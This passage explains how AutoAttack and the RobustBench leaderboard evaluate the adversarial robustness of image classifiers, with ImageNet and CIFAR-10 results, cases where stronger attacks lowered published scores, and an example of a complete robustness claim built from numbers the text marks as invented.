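A second reason to use targets in FAB is that the untargeted version computes the gradient of every class score at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version needs only the boundary between the target class and the correct one.

AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine target classes, which cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, so its search is much less complete on ImageNet. If the only wrong class that an allowed perturbation can reach initially ranks tenth or lower among the wrong classes, AutoAttack can find it only through its two untargeted attacks or by chance while targeting another class. Most of the evidence that AutoAttack works well also comes from CIFAR-10.

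### RobustBench's settings and rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It tests ImageNet models against a white-box attacker with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. This budget comes from earlier papers and was chosen on the assumption that changes of this size don't alter an image's true label. The ImageNet evaluation command in the software guide uses 5,000 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at accuracies near 50%.

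A model must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It does not solve an optimization problem while classifying.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses outside these limits usually just make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. The designers must also have a public paper and share the trained weights, publicly or privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model without weights if its designers ran AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified.

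The leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy, one for the AutoAttack result and one for the lowest accuracy anyone has measured within the same threat model, including results from adaptive attacks that outsiders submit. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, which is more than ten images out of 5,000. Such a drop is one sign of gradient masking.

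### Results at 4/255

The ImageNet leaderboard for L-infinity attacks had six models when Croce and colleagues described it. By July 2026 it had 30, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much robustness reduces clean accuracy. The 30 models average 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy averages 73.1% and ranges from 52.9% to 81.5%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 19 adversarially trained networks on 1,000 random validation images. These are some of their results at 4/255, with each network's size in millions of parameters:

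| Network | Size | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2019 release | 24 | 63.4% | 34.3% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 24 | 67.0% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152, newly trained | 57 | 72.4% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| XCiT-L | 180 | 75.8% | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| ViT-B | 83 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | 47 | 76.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
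| Swin-L | 187 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

XCiT, ViT and Swin are transformers, networks that learn which parts of an image to relate to one another. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network like the ResNets, but it shares several design features with modern transformers.

Croce and Hein, who appear to have tested the same 2019 ResNet-50, measured 27.6%. The two samples of 1,000 images differ, and chance could produce a gap of 3.3 points.

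The 62.3% for Swin-L was the best result in 2023. The best of the ten models in the July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues reached only 53.9%, so the study seems to have left out the strongest networks. Later models may be better than Swin-L, and some build directly on this work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025, seven of which were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller versions of these two, or models built on their weights.

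Size explains only part of the progress. ResNet-152 has more parameters than Swin-S but scores 8.9 points lower. Training also makes a large difference. Swin-S reached 48.7% with plain adversarial training. Adding random distortions of the training images raised this to 49.7%, then blending pairs of images and their labels raised it to 54.9%, and two smaller changes raised it to 55.6%. The ResNets were not trained the same way, because Liu and colleagues considered some of these techniques unsuitable for them, so the table overstates how much the change of architecture contributed.

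Pretraining on more data barely improved the score. Liu and colleagues took a published Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and trained it adversarially on ordinary ImageNet. It scored 57.4%, compared with 57.3% without the extra images, though it reached that level sooner.

They also tried starting from the image half of CLIP, a vision-language model that learns from pictures and their captions. A ViT-B that started this way scored 42.8% under AutoAttack, 6.9 points less than the one they trained from scratch, and its clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.0%. They suggest that the image half had to relearn its features once it was separated from the text half. This result comes from a single network and is weak evidence of how a complete vision-language model would do under attack.

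Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-L scored 84.3% on the full validation set with ordinary training and 78.1% with adversarial training. Bunzel compared each of the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench with published results for ordinary training of the same architecture, and found an average loss of 8.5 points. He argues that robustness papers should always include this comparison, because a company that reads only "84% clean accuracy" cannot tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by two points or ten.

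### Feature denoising under AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues benchmarked one of the six early ImageNet defenses, the feature denoising network of 2018. They appear to have used the published version, since its clean accuracy on the full validation set was 65.4% in their test and 65.3% in the original paper. It scored 41.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

The same network had scored 42.6% at 16/255 when the attacker had to make it predict a randomly chosen class. For this network, restricting the attacker to a random target almost exactly offset a perturbation budget four times as large.

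AutoAttack also changes how the network compares with a plain ResNet-152 that Liu and colleagues trained adversarially at 4/255. After 100 steps of PGD, the two are 0.8 points apart (48.8% and 49.6%). Under AutoAttack they are 5.7 points apart (41.0% and 46.7%). Feature denoising lost 7.8 points between the two tests, more than any of the other 18 networks. (XCiT-L came next with 7.5. Its 57.1% after 100 PGD steps is higher than the 55.7% it scored after one step, which suggests either a misprint or that PGD had trouble with it.)

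Two other early methods have AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy of free adversarial training fell from a reported 46.19% to 41.47%. Local linearity regularization was the one case where AutoAttack did not lower the published figure, giving 52.84% compared with 52.81%. The original evaluation used 200 steps from each of 20 starts for each of nine wrong classes, or 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points with 1,900 gradient steps and the random search.

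### When a stronger attack lowers the score

AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and other attacks have lowered several results on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, though usually only slightly. Adding a multi-targeted attack lowered the top entry of 2021 from 66.58% to 66.56% and the third from 64.64% to 64.58%.

One model fell much further, from the 52.4% its designers had reported to 18.50% under AutoAttack. Like the network that Tramèr and colleagues brought down to 0.16%, it keeps only the largest signals in each layer. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done better than the gradient attacks, so they ran it from 30 random starts instead of one and got 7.40%. This case prompted the warning about Square Attack. The model meets all three entry conditions, so meeting them does not guarantee a reliable result.

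A more recent case involves MeanSparse, a CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel calls the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The guide to RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, second to a model with 73.71%. The guide's table seems to give the lowest known accuracy, since it lists the 2021 leader at 66.56%, the result from the multi-targeted attack. A stronger attack therefore probably lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by 2.18 points and moved it out of first place, though neither source names the attack.

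The warning appears only if random search finds something that the gradient attacks missed, so a defense that hampers both kinds of attack can score well without triggering it.

Researchers can also overfit to a fixed public test. If a group tries twenty versions of a defense and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score, it may unintentionally choose a version that AutoAttack happens to attack badly. Researchers can likewise overfit attacks to the few well-known models on which they develop them. On the most popular CIFAR-10 model, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 points, which is little evidence of how either would perform on other models.

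Scionis and colleagues add that AutoAttack cannot check how close it has come to the worst case, and that it does not let a tester trade accuracy for speed. They built sets of attacks from a larger pool, each with a fixed limit on computation. Under L-infinity, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defenses, judged over the full range of budgets. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components.

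### Defenses and budgets outside the standard test

Randomized defenses need a modified attack. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step, drop FAB, and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helps on average over 20 tries. They report the mean accuracy over five runs. In all nine of their tests of randomized defenses on CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. For one model, it was 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

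RobustBench does not accept these models. It also excludes defenses that run an optimization during classification, and most that clean each image with a diffusion model, because the cleaning usually involves random noise. Anyone who proposes an excluded defense has to write an adaptive attack and justify it, and the result should not be ranked alongside AutoAttack scores.

Another gap is that models are evaluated at a single budget, 4/255. At 8/255, Liu and colleagues found the feature denoising network more robust than their own ResNet-152, the reverse of the order at 4/255. This makes sense because the feature denoising network was trained at 16/255. One earlier study had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another had found no difference, which Liu and colleagues also attribute to differing budgets.

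### The case for a fixed benchmark

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, without claiming that it was the best possible attack. Used this way, it would have exposed most of the inflated claims among the 49 models they examined.

Croce and colleagues defend the leaderboard on practical grounds. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and because each one is different, they cannot serve as a common measure. An earlier site, robust-ml.org, relied entirely on volunteers to submit attacks and received too few to stay up to date. They argue that if the models are restricted, a fixed attack can usually give an accurate figure, and outside results can correct it when it doesn't. They promise to replace AutoAttack if another attack without settings does consistently better with similar compute.

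An early version of the RobustBench site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, said that one can estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks". The later software guide makes the slightly weaker claim that one can do so "mostly without adaptive attacks".

That seems about right for ordinary adversarially trained networks, where stronger attacks have lowered the score by only a few hundredths of a point. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of those attacks came from the defenses' own designers and resembled the targeted searches already in AutoAttack. For a defense with a new mechanism, the drop from 18.50% to 7.40% is the better guide. Designers of such a defense should treat the AutoAttack score as a starting point and then try to lower it with stronger attacks.

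### A model claim

With invented numbers, a complete claim for a network that filters its input could read like this:

> The network correctly classifies 72.1% of ImageNet validation images without an attack, and at most 48.2% against a white-box attacker who seeks any wrong class and may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. An image counts toward the 48.2% only if the network classifies it correctly under both the standard version of AutoAttack, which alone gives 48.5%, and an adaptive attack that bypasses the input filter. The adaptive attack ran until more steps and restarts broke no further images. The sample is 5,000 images drawn at random before testing, with a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points, and includes images the network gets wrong without an attack. The weights, attack code and list of surviving images are public.
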